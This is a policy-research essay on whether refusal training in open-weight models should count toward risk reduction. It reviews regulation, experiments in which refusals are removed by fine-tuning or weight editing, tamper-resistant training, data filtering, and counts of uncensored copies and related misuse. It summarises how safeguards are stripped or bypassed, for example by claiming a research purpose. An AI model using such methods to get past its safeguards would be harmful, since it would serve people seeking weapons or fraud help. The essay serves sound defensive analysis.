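Tse and colleagues explain that under European rules, someone who significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk becomes its "provider" and takes on a provider's duties. This might discourage a company from selling an uncensored version of a powerful model, but it is much less likely to discourage an anonymous uploader. The modifier's legal responsibility is therefore a weak reason to give the original developer more credit for refusal training.

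China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, also asks developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about risks and specify prohibited uses. These measures have a similar limit, because restrictions attached to the original model often disappear when someone uploads a modified version.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires transparency. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework that describes how they identify dangerous capabilities, apply mitigations, and review before deployment whether those mitigations are adequate. The law's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so it covers the release of weights. Developers must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment when they deploy a new frontier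 model.

SB 53 does not specify how developers should count a safeguard that users can remove. A developer could measure a model with its refusals intact or remove them first, and either way it could meet the requirement to describe its method. The law does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer might violate that rule if it described refusals as reliable protection in an open release while knowing that they failed after brief retraining. It probably would not violate the rule if it disclosed the weakness and still gave the refusals credit.

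New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Like SB 53, it appears to let developers decide how to treat removable safeguards, so a framework that gave refusals full credit could probably satisfy both laws if it described that choice accurately. Publication can still help, because outside experts can criticise a framework that relies on refusals in open weights, and regulators can compare the developer's conduct with what it promised.

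## Experiments on removing refusals and on making safeguards last

California and New York let developers decide how to count a safeguard that users can remove. That decision should depend partly on how hard the safeguard is to remove, which researchers have been measuring since 2023. Ordinary refusal training has been easy to remove in these tests. Some newer safeguards last longer, but defeating them still takes few resources compared with what a determined attacker could use.

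### The findings of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, Meta's 70-billion-parameter chat model, with a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. At about the same time, Yang and colleagues and Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples could weaken a model's refusals (recounted in Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*). In 2024 Arditi and colleagues made models comply with harmful requests by editing their weights without any training.

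Researchers often measure the effort needed to remove a safeguard in training steps, each a small update to the weights. *Deep Ignorance* reports that several hundred steps or fewer were consistently enough to undo existing methods for making models resist tampering. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) say that such attacks take negligible computing power, whether they target unlearning or refusal training.

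Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's safety training, and Guo and colleagues reported in 2026 that 1,000 harmless examples could make a model unlearn refusal. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could cause harm. Someone fine-tunes a model for an ordinary purpose, unintentionally weakens its refusals, and then publishes the model or offers access to it. People with worse intentions can then use it.

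Many people download open weights precisely because they want to customise them, so accidental loss adds to the doubts about full credit.

### Why a behaviour learned late is easier to undo

A model's knowledge of virology, learned in pretraining, is closely connected to its other knowledge of biology and its general ability to read and reason. Refusal training comes later and is much shorter. It can succeed by teaching the model to recognise a dangerous request and begin its answer by declining, while leaving the rest of the model almost unchanged.

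Jain and colleagues called this kind of late change a "wrapper" in a 2023 paper that *Deep Ignorance* quotes. They found that fine-tuning usually leaves the underlying capability in place, even when it appears to have changed, so a little more training brings it back. An attacker can remove refusals by breaking the link between recognising a dangerous request and declining it, without teaching the model any biology. If the model was never trained on the biology, the attacker has to find the missing material and train the model on it.

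Kuo and colleagues found some support for this account in the internal activity of a small model they had edited to remove its refusals. The harmful requests that the model now answered had come to resemble harmless ones internally, and it still refused those that remained distinct. But it also refused several that had come to resemble harmless ones, so the link between recognition and refusal is probably not the whole mechanism.

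If refusal training only stops a model from sharing what it knows, removing the refusals should leave that knowledge intact. Dombrowski and colleagues tested this across a wide range of model sizes.

### The Safety Gap Toolkit

Dombrowski and colleagues work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. In July 2025 they published software that tests a model with its refusals in place, removes them, and tests it again. The difference between the two results is the safety gap that Tse and colleagues want developers to estimate. Dombrowski and colleagues measure it in what they call effective dangerous capability. A model is dangerous in this sense only if it knows the answer and is also willing to give it, so they multiply two rates:

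effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The accuracy figure comes from WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions are mostly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, so models rarely refuse them. The software also checks which of the four answers has the highest probability under the model, so a refusal cannot lower the score.

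To measure compliance, the team used 1,111 open-ended harmful requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Another language model judged whether each response complied or refused. The team did not publish any of the responses because of the danger.

The researchers tested five Llama 3 models (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) and five Qwen2.5 models (0.5 billion to 72 billion). They removed refusals by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers and, separately, by editing the weights directly. They also fine-tuned models on harmless data to study the accidental loss of refusals.

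Among the Llama models, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% at the smallest size to about 85% at the largest. Removing the refusals barely changed these scores, as the wrapper account predicts, but it raised compliance with dangerous requests from typically under 5% to up to 95%.

The next table applies those two compliance rates to the smallest and largest Llama models. The results are only illustrative because the real rates varied by model.

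| | 1 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55% | 85% |
| Effective dangerous capability with refusals (5% compliance) | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Effective dangerous capability without refusals (95% compliance) | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Safety gap | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The gap widens because the larger model has more knowledge. It probably widens faster than these figures show, since random guessing gets a quarter of the answers right. *Deep Ignorance* also reports that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so the smallest model's 55% may reflect very little knowledge.

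With refusals in place, effective dangerous capability stayed roughly flat as the models grew, because refusals improved along with knowledge. The main exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which complied more often than the others even before modification. A developer that tested only the unmodified versions could easily conclude that larger models were no more dangerous than smaller ones.

Giving full credit means counting the whole gap as risk that the developer has removed. In the illustration, the credit for refusals is about 95% at both model sizes, but the capability that returns when someone removes them is 50% greater in the larger model.

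The study covers only two model families, whose developers had not designed the safeguards to resist tampering. Multiplying the two rates is also a crude way to estimate danger. The result would be too high if a model answered harmless exam questions correctly but gave poor advice on dangerous tasks, as might happen.

A high refusal rate can be misleading even if the weights are unchanged. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report for FAR.AI, in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly but with up to 99.4% under a simple bypass.

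### Tamper-resistant training

Some researchers have tried to train refusals that survive fine-tuning by an attacker. TAR, by Tamirisa and colleagues, simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and rewards the model for still refusing afterwards. SEAM, by Wang and colleagues, ties harmful and harmless skills together, so that anyone who trains the model for harm also damages its general ability.

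Qi and colleagues had already found that TAR could fail after small changes to the fine-tuning. In May 2026 Kuo and colleagues tested whether an attacker needed to fine-tune at all. They protected Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters with TAR and SEAM, then tried two simple attacks that involve no training. The more effective attack edits the weights. The table shows the share of harmful requests from three standard tests that the largest model answered before and after that edit.

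| Test | Ordinary refusal training | With SEAM | With TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM did little better than ordinary refusal training. This is not very surprising, because SEAM mainly defends against harmful training and the attack did not involve any.

TAR did better, but its HarmBench result seems to overstate how well it resisted the attack. The model was already answering 29% of those requests before the attack, and elsewhere in the paper Kuo and colleagues report the rate after the attack as 77%, not 33%. However, the researchers counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 variants of the attack worked, so a single attempt would usually succeed less often. Trying only ten well-chosen variants still achieved about 85% of the full effect on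 average.

TAR also made the model much less capable. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 68.0% with ordinary refusal training, 63.0% with SEAM and 47.4% with TAR. Few developers would accept a 20-point loss. This loss may also explain some of TAR's apparent resistance, since a less capable model may write fewer answers that a judge would call harmful.

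Both methods also worked less well on larger models. On BeaverTails, the attack succeeded against TAR 16% of the time at 1 billion parameters, 22% at 3 billion and 26% at 8 billion. Against SEAM, it succeeded 38%, 41% and 73% of the time. Three small models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect the methods to work better on large models.

Kuo and colleagues then tested five defences against harmful fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the ordinary model answered 76.6% of harmful requests, and TAR, the best of the five defences, lowered this to 50.4%. Adding the team's own defence against weight editing lowered it to 43.0%, but editing the weights of the same model still worked 67.0% of the time. Attackers can choose either method, so a risk assessment should use the 67.0% figure. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust safety will probably require removing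 harmful knowledge instead of suppressing it.

### Filtering what a language model learns

Developers can try to do this from the start by filtering the training data. The *Deep Ignorance* team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests.

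The team then tried to teach the missing material back to the models. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens (words and word fragments) of relevant text. Models with the best safeguards added after pretraining withstood less than a tenth as much. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles how a model processes harmful material. Filtering is therefore less likely than circuit breaking to be undone by accident.

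When the researchers put a passage containing the missing information in the prompt, a filtered model could use it about as well as an unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. The team points out that an attacker who can find such a passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That is a fair point about experts, but a beginner may need the model to explain the passage.

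Filtering training data also seems unable to make refusals last. The team examined models that Maini and colleagues had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that the filtering did not consistently improve resistance to fine-tuning. The team suspects that filtering works for precise facts, which a model learns from a small share of its training documents, but not for general tendencies such as a willingness to comply.

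The amount of filtering also matters. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic filtered information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* reports that this cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, and preserved useful abilities. The reduction is worthwhile, but much of the capability remained even before anyone tried to restore it.

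### Is 10,000 steps a lot?

The result was a large improvement in relative terms. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, described filtering as potentially over ten times more effective at resisting harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training. But those defences took very little fine-tuning to defeat. *Deep Ignorance* says its result is not very large in absolute terms, because someone with the equipment and skill to run 100 fine-tuning steps could almost certainly run several thousand more at little extra cost.

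Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such attack costs about $50 in computing. They treat 10,000 steps as roughly the most that recovery takes, whereas *Deep Ignorance* reports that its models withstood that many. Full recovery might therefore cost more than $50, but a modest increase would stop few people who already had the data and the skill.

Getting the data may be harder. Producing WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and *Deep Ignorance* says an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and get substantial help from experts. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate assumes a suitable dataset is available. Defeating the same safeguard could therefore cost $50 for someone who has the data and hundreds of times more for someone who has to create it.

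This makes computing cost a poor measure of durability. It also suggests that a developer's estimate could become outdated as soon as someone published a good dataset.

### Filtered protein models

UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes used filtering to justify publishing a model's weights. The institute and its collaborators tested how well that justification holds for protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins instead of from text. Scientists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The models are relatively small, and developers usually release them openly.

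Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much on non-viral proteins.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins they had left out of training. The table shows the computing needed to restore performance on viral protein sequences. An exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations. The costs for the two smaller models are calculated from the researchers' price for the largest.

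| Model size | Computing needed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million parameters | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 |
| 3 billion parameters | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 |

Larger models cost more to restore. They learned faster from each training step, but not by enough to make up for how much further behind filtering had left them. This is somewhat encouraging for developers of large models, although restoring even the largest model tested cost less than $80.

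The average also combines groups that needed different amounts of computing. At 650 million parameters, restoring performance on viral pathogens of concern took about a third as much computing as restoring it on the group that needed the most. A developer that reported only an overall figure could overstate how well the filter protects against the harm the developer is most concerned about.

Some of the lost ability returned even without viral data. When the team fine-tuned the largest filtered model to predict mutations using only non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of its original gap on one set of viral tests and 33% on another. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore partly undo the effect of filtering, at least for this kind of model. Harmless text had no such effect on the language models in *Deep Ignorance*.

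One result supports combining filtering with limits on access to data. Removing a family of viruses from the training data mainly affected performance on that family, so the models apparently could not easily make up for the missing proteins by learning from others. Keeping dangerous data from attackers could therefore protect a filtered model. However, most of the relevant protein data is already public, so this would work better for new data than for existing data.

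Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and used a single design, so the exact costs could differ with other training runs or designs. A cheaper attack may also exist. Scale, an AI data company, and several research partners reported that harmful knowledge may persist in filtered biological models such as Evo 2, and that common techniques can recover it.

### What a durability measurement would need

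Partial credit depends on *s*, the share of a group whom refusals stop. These studies report training steps, tokens, dollars and success rates, but none measures *s*, so a reviewer still has to guess it. A cost of $80 would deter almost nobody who knew how to fine-tune a model, but someone who had never used a command line might be unable to use even a free method.

A better study would recruit people with the skills of the group in question, give them a realistic amount of time and money, and count how many removed the safeguard from a harmless test model. Participants should be free to use any public tools they can find, because a real attacker would. This would directly estimate *s* for that group, though paid volunteers may try less hard than someone with a strong motive.

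The measurement should also use the working attack that needs the fewest resources. SEAM could look durable against fine-tuning and still fail against an attack that uses no fine-tuning, so a defence's developers should not be the only people choosing the attacks. Outside testers should include fine-tuning on harmless data and combinations of methods. Even then, a failed attack gives only a lower bound on how badly the model could behave, as *Deep Ignorance* notes about its own tests.

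After each attack, testers should measure refusal and ability separately, as METR recommended for gpt-oss, because a safeguard may still reduce risk if the model complies but performs the harmful task badly. The safeguard has failed if the model is both willing and competent. Testers should measure the specific harm in the framework's threshold, on the model the developer intends to release, because a result from a smaller related model could be badly wrong.

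Good results would still increase credit by less than one might expect, because durability mainly matters for people with some skill. People who never alter models can't remove refusals, whether ordinary or tamper-resistant. In the earlier invented example for catastrophic harm, refusals earned a credit of 12% before modified copies appeared. If they also stopped everyone in the skilled group, the credit would rise to only 24%.

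Durable safeguards could help more by delaying the first modified copy. A reviewer who credits this delay should state how long it is likely to last and reduce the credit accordingly.

### Larger models, lost ability and real harm

The best open models are far larger than most of those in these experiments. Kuo and colleagues tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, the *Deep Ignorance* models had 6.9 billion, and the largest protein model had 3 billion. Dombrowski and colleagues worked with a model of 405 billion parameters, but their software could not modify it on eight H100 processors. They had to write a separate method for a compressed version, which they could fine-tune but could not edit to remove its refusals.

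Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, has used filtering at a much larger scale. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking data before releasing the weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts the model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, more than 400 times the size of the *Deep Ignorance* models. The published experiments give little idea of how hard it would be to restore the missing skills.

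Maiwald and colleagues think the cost of undoing a filter could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. In their results, it rose roughly in proportion to model size between 650 million and 3 billion parameters. If that pattern continued up to the 816 billion parameters of Muse Spark Open, the computing would cost about $13,000 to $21,000. But Muse Spark Open uses only 42 billion parameters at a time, and scaling by that number gives about $700 to $1,100. Extending results from small protein models to a large language model is guesswork, and neither estimate includes data or staff. A professional team could still afford either amount.

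It is also unclear how much ability a model loses when someone modifies it. In the Safety Gap study, a judge usually rated fine-tuned models' answers to trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points lower in quality, though the loss was smaller for larger models. Editing the weights caused no noticeable loss. Kuo and colleagues found that the same kind of edit lowered an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model's MMLU score by only one point. OpenAI's version of gpt-oss without refusals kept its score on advanced science questions.

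So removing a model's refusals probably does little harm to its performance, at least on short questions. Long tasks could be different. Planning an attack or working through a series of failed experiments may require hundreds of correct steps, and a small loss of reliability at each step could add up. These studies did not test modified models on such tasks.

These experiments also did not measure whether a modified model would help a real person cause harm. WMDP tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and the other tests mostly rely on a language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. A compliant answer may be wrong or too vague to use, and a correct one may add nothing to what an attacker could learn from a textbook. The protein tests are even less direct evidence of real harm, and Maiwald and colleagues write that no benchmark yet connects such scores to biological risk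 for this kind of model.

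## Field evidence on casual misuse and modified copies

Giving refusal training partial credit assumes that many would-be misusers give up when a model refuses, instead of rewording the request, switching models or downloading a copy that someone else has modified. Laboratory experiments on removing refusal training don't test this assumption. There is little field evidence, and most of it concerns how easily people can get modified copies, rather than what they do after a refusal.

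### The claim in the International AI Safety Report 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) states that many users of open-weight models "will not have the skill or incentive" to remove safeguards, but that highly motivated malicious actors are a concern.

The claim about ordinary users has no cited source. It is plausible for users in general, since most people who use a chatbot have never fine-tuned one, but people who want to cause harm have more incentive to do so. The claim about motivated actors rests on laboratory studies in which researchers removed safeguards cheaply. Those studies show that a motivated person could do it, but not how many have.

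Bengio and colleagues also write that takedowns by hosting sites are a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. They cite only the page of one withdrawn model, which is weak evidence of how people behave. They do list the real-world effectiveness of technical measures against misuse of open models as a key evidence gap.

### How many modified copies there are

Several groups have counted modified copies on Hugging Face, the largest public host. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, traced the links between models and training datasets to find models without safeguards. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched for keywords that people use to advertise such models. The AI security company 10a Labs combined keyword searches with an AI classifier in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will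 never say 'no'* gives the number of listings for one popular method of removing safeguards.

| Source | Published | What the figure covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | August 2025 | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | October 2025 | Listings that matched the keywords | 8,608 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Models modified by one method | Over 6,000 |
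| 10a Labs | September 2026 | Original modified models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | September 2026 | Compressed copies of modified models | 8,164 |

The totals differ mainly because the sources use different definitions. The most popular model in Lin and colleagues' set, with more than 19 million downloads, is a base model that had no refusals to remove. Sokhansanj's keywords included "roleplay", which could match models that nobody modified to change their safety behavior. The 10a Labs figures come closest to a count of modified copies, though no human checked the classifier's decisions.

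10a Labs found that the number of new modified originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after a tool that automates the process appeared in late 2025. The number of accounts publishing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,050 in a few months. Some of those people might have started anyway, but the jump suggests that many of them had lacked the skill, and that the process now requires much less of it.

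About a thousand publishers is a tiny number compared with the number of people who use open models, so these figures are consistent with the claim that most users never modify one. But each publisher can supply modified copies to everyone else, which weakens the case for giving refusal training partial credit.

### How often the copies refuse, and how soon they appear

Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models on unsafe requests, including ones for election disinformation and criminal instructions. Unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests on average, and modified ones with 80.0%. Some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as versions with 70 billion.

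These rates resemble the values of *s* for the casual group in the earlier invented example, but they do not confirm those values. A refusal rate is a share of requests, whereas *s* is a share of people, and one person can make many requests.

People may not need a modified copy to get past refusals. CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) describes a pilot in which Tech Against Terrorism sent terrorism-related requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Compliance rose from 17% when the stated purpose was to cause harm to 42% when it was research, although the technical content of the requests stayed the same. Lying about one's purpose takes no technical skill. The testers sent each request only once, so a persistent user would probably get further.

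Across the pilot, the models fully refused 57% of requests and answered another 15% after warning the user. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. The refusal rate for explosives would therefore be a poor measure of how well refusals reduce terrorism risk in general. The two models with no safety training left complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

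The article also reports that people have stripped the safeguards from some large open models within days of release. This is not an average delay, but if the first usable modified copy appeared after a week and people used the model for a year, modified copies would be unavailable for only about 2% of that time.

### What hosts do about them

According to Lin and colleagues, uploading these models violates Hugging Face's content policy, but the company acts only when users report them. A third of the models the researchers found had also spread to at least one of five other leading platforms.

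Redistribution makes removal harder. 10a Labs estimates that other people repackage each modified original an average of 2.4 times, usually compressing it to run on ordinary computers. One account that had published 936 such copies disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers collected their data, but they report that further copies remain in circulation. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies, so hosts could probably reduce the supply more by acting against a few large redistributors than by pursuing the many people who make the originals.

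Hosts also have reasons not to ban every modified model. Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that such models help with cybersecurity research and with catching bad actors. The developer of one removal tool told NPR he was working to keep it available if the hosts took modified models down. A ban might still stop the least persistent users, the group for which partial credit matters most.

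### Modified models inside ordinary apps

Downloading and running a model takes some effort, but many people now encounter modified models in ready-made software. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use, recommend or default to a modified model. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to 140 to 188 by late 2025. The rise began before the surge in modified models and coincided with easier ways to install them, so inconvenience seems to have limited their use more than lack of supply did.

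Among the applications, 110 mention the messaging service Telegram. This is especially relevant to casual misuse because their developers can offer a modified model as a chat contact, which anyone can use without installing a model. Lin and colleagues also identified 52 web applications whose users may never see a refusal because the underlying models lack safeguards. One of these applications reportedly had more than 14,000 active users.

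Most of this use may be harmless or merely distasteful. The 10a Labs classifier labelled 25% of the applications explicitly malicious and the rest ambiguous. The malicious label covered applications that developers designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or malware, but it also included a broad category of content that specifically exploits the absence of safeguards. General chatbots were the largest category of application overall, at 37%.

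### Documented misuse

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that attackers were combining hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". According to Martin, the agency said that attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, although attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and the tools gave them no new capability. The NCSC's post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, advises organisations on defending themselves.

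It is unclear whether these attackers used modified copies, and they may not have needed to. The hacking frameworks came from legitimate security testing, and a request to test a network can look the same whether it comes from a tester or an attacker. *Guardrails Under Test* cites a joint British and American government evaluation of Kimi K3 in which the hosted version's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits. OpenAI's gpt-oss likewise never refused the hacking tasks in its own tests. If the attackers' models behaved similarly, refusal training would not have hindered the attacks even without modification. The mention of illegal resellers suggests that some attackers preferred unauthorised access to hosted models.

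The best-documented misuse of modified open models involves images. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* says that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This is strong evidence that offenders will use modified models when they can get them. The evidence applies only partly to language models, because image models tend to be much smaller and, as Sokhansanj notes, people modify them and run them on their own machines far more often.

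The evidence on terrorism is mostly anecdotal. NPR reports that someone in a pro-Islamic State chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a named building. If the claim is true, the person had already found a model without working refusals. It would still be unclear whether the model's answers were correct or whether an ordinary model had refused first.

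NPR also describes a case on a cybercrime forum that comes closer to showing what happens after a refusal. One user asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended a tool for removing them. The safeguards had evidently hindered the first user, as partial credit assumes, but the user needed only one forum post to get help. Lin and colleagues saw the same pattern in three underground forums, where experienced users gave newcomers instructions and scripts for building their own malicious services.

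Tech Against Terrorism has also recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which people used AI as an operational assistant. These cases involved at least 11 tools of different kinds, so the total is not a count of failures by open models.

### Would terrorists bother?

An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that many of the threats people expect from terrorists' use of AI remain hypothetical. Terrorists have historically preferred tools that are cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* likewise expects extremists to use AI opportunistically, with cumulative rather than revolutionary effects, especially in propaganda. Refusals may do little to prevent propaganda when the individual requests are for ordinary tasks such as translation or graphic design.

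*Guardrails Under Test* accepts most of the sceptical argument but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that a modified model on a private computer is cheap and easy to use, and that no company can log the conversation or close the account. This is persuasive for models that run on a laptop. The sceptics still have a good point about motivation, because someone who wants the simplest tool may not look for a modified model if an ordinary chatbot or search engine is good enough. In that case, though, the open model's refusals would not have prevented the attack either.

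### How developers' and distributors' choices could contribute

In the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026), Casper, Kamachee and colleagues assume that a major AI-enabled terrorist attack will happen and ask which mistakes could contribute to it. They consider AI developers, distributors and governments, describe two hypothetical scenarios, and make nine falsifiable predictions. The exercise does not establish how likely an attack is, but it is useful here because no single organisation controls every step from training a model to running it on a user's computer.

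The field evidence suggests where that route is weak. A developer could publish a dangerous model after testing only the version that refuses. A host could leave modified copies online until someone complains, and a company that runs models for customers could offer one of those copies as a service. Each might reasonably think that someone else was providing the main safeguard. A developer that lowers its risk rating because of refusals is in effect assuming that distributors will keep modified copies away from the people those refusals are meant to stop.

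*Guardrails Under Test* recommends testing, before an open release, how hard refusals are to remove, and placing obligations on the companies that run models for others. Those obligations would be most useful for models too large to run at home.

### Hardware is a separate barrier, and hosting lowers it

Most casual users cannot run the largest open models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. The supply of modified models reflects this limit. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of the entries have between 3 billion and 8 billion parameters.

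Refusals can be more effective in very large models because casual users lack the hardware to run a modified copy. They will probably use the model through a hosting company, which usually serves the original version with its refusals and may add filters. A developer could therefore make a better case for crediting refusals against casual misuse in a model with trillions of parameters than in one that fits on a laptop.

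The case depends on nobody hosting a modified copy cheaply. Such hosting was rare in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on a major service offering many companies' models. But 10a Labs describes a commercial provider that sells access to uncensored models for as little as $0.20 per million input tokens and commissioned a 24-billion-parameter one. *Guardrails Under Test* warns that someone could host a frontier model stripped of its safeguards from a permissive jurisdiction, and calls model size "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property".

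Privately run machines could also widen access, since a person without suitable hardware may be able to use someone else's. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that a joint search with the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,000 publicly reachable computers running open models, outside the monitoring that platforms normally provide. About 23,000 of them accounted for most of the activity. Most owners presumably have legitimate purposes, and a reachable machine does not necessarily run a modified or especially large model.

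Risk assessors should therefore list hardware as a separate barrier and state when they expect it to fall. If they counted its protection as part of the credit for refusals, that credit would look permanent, even though one new hosting service could remove much of it.

### What downloads and incident reports leave out

Download counts are a poor measure of misuse because they don't distinguish criminals from researchers or hobbyists. Sokhansanj points out that the same person may download a model again for each new device or cloud session, and Hugging Face publishes no figures for individual users. The count can also be too low because it misses people who use a copy through an app or get it from another site.

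A hosting company can at least see that a customer asked for something dangerous and then stopped. When the model runs on a private computer, nobody else sees the request, so an attempt that a refusal deters leaves almost no trace. Casper and colleagues say the spread, use and effects of open models are difficult to track for the same reason. A low number of incidents could mean that refusals work, that few people try, or that investigators miss most cases.

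Reported incidents are also a biased sample. *Guardrails Under Test* calls arrests and prosecutions a lagging indicator because they reflect conduct from months or years earlier and include only cases that led to charges. Hosted chatbots keep records that investigators may be able to obtain, while a private model may leave little evidence. The record probably overstates the share of misuse that involves hosted models, and careless offenders are probably easier to catch than skilled ones.

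### A study that could measure deterrence

Researchers could measure deterrence directly with a randomised trial. They would train a model to refuse a harmless task, such as solving a particular kind of puzzle, and recruit people who have never altered a model. Each participant would get the same payment for completing the task and would be randomly assigned to one of three groups:

1. People in the first group use a version that does not refuse.
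2. People in the second group use the refusing version, and no modified copy exists.
3. People in the third group use the refusing version, but a modified copy is available on a realistic imitation of a model-hosting site. The researchers do not mention it.

The share whom refusals stop is then:

s = 1 − (completion rate with refusals / completion rate without refusals)

As an invented example, suppose 60% of the first group complete the task, 15% of the second and 45% of the third. Then *s* is 75% without modified copies and 25% with them. With about 170 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 60% and 45%.

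The researchers should give participants several weeks and record what they do after the first refusal, because rewording the request and finding a modified copy reveal different weaknesses. The trial should also vary the payment, since a result that holds only for a small reward would be weak evidence of what determined people would do. A fourth group could use a model too large for their own computers, with and without access to a hosted modified copy, to separate the effect of hardware from the effect of refusals.

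The trial should recruit both beginners and experts in subjects such as biology. It would complement the earlier proposal to test whether skilled people can remove a safeguard, since it measures what unskilled people do when others may already have removed it.

The trial's main weakness is that it uses a forbidden puzzle in place of a real crime. A refusal to help with a real crime might remind someone that the plan is wrong or make them fear getting caught, and the trial would miss that effect. Real offenders may also be far more persistent than paid volunteers. Hosting companies could check the results against their own records by measuring how often customers return with a reworded request after a serious refusal, although they could not track anyone who switched to a private model.
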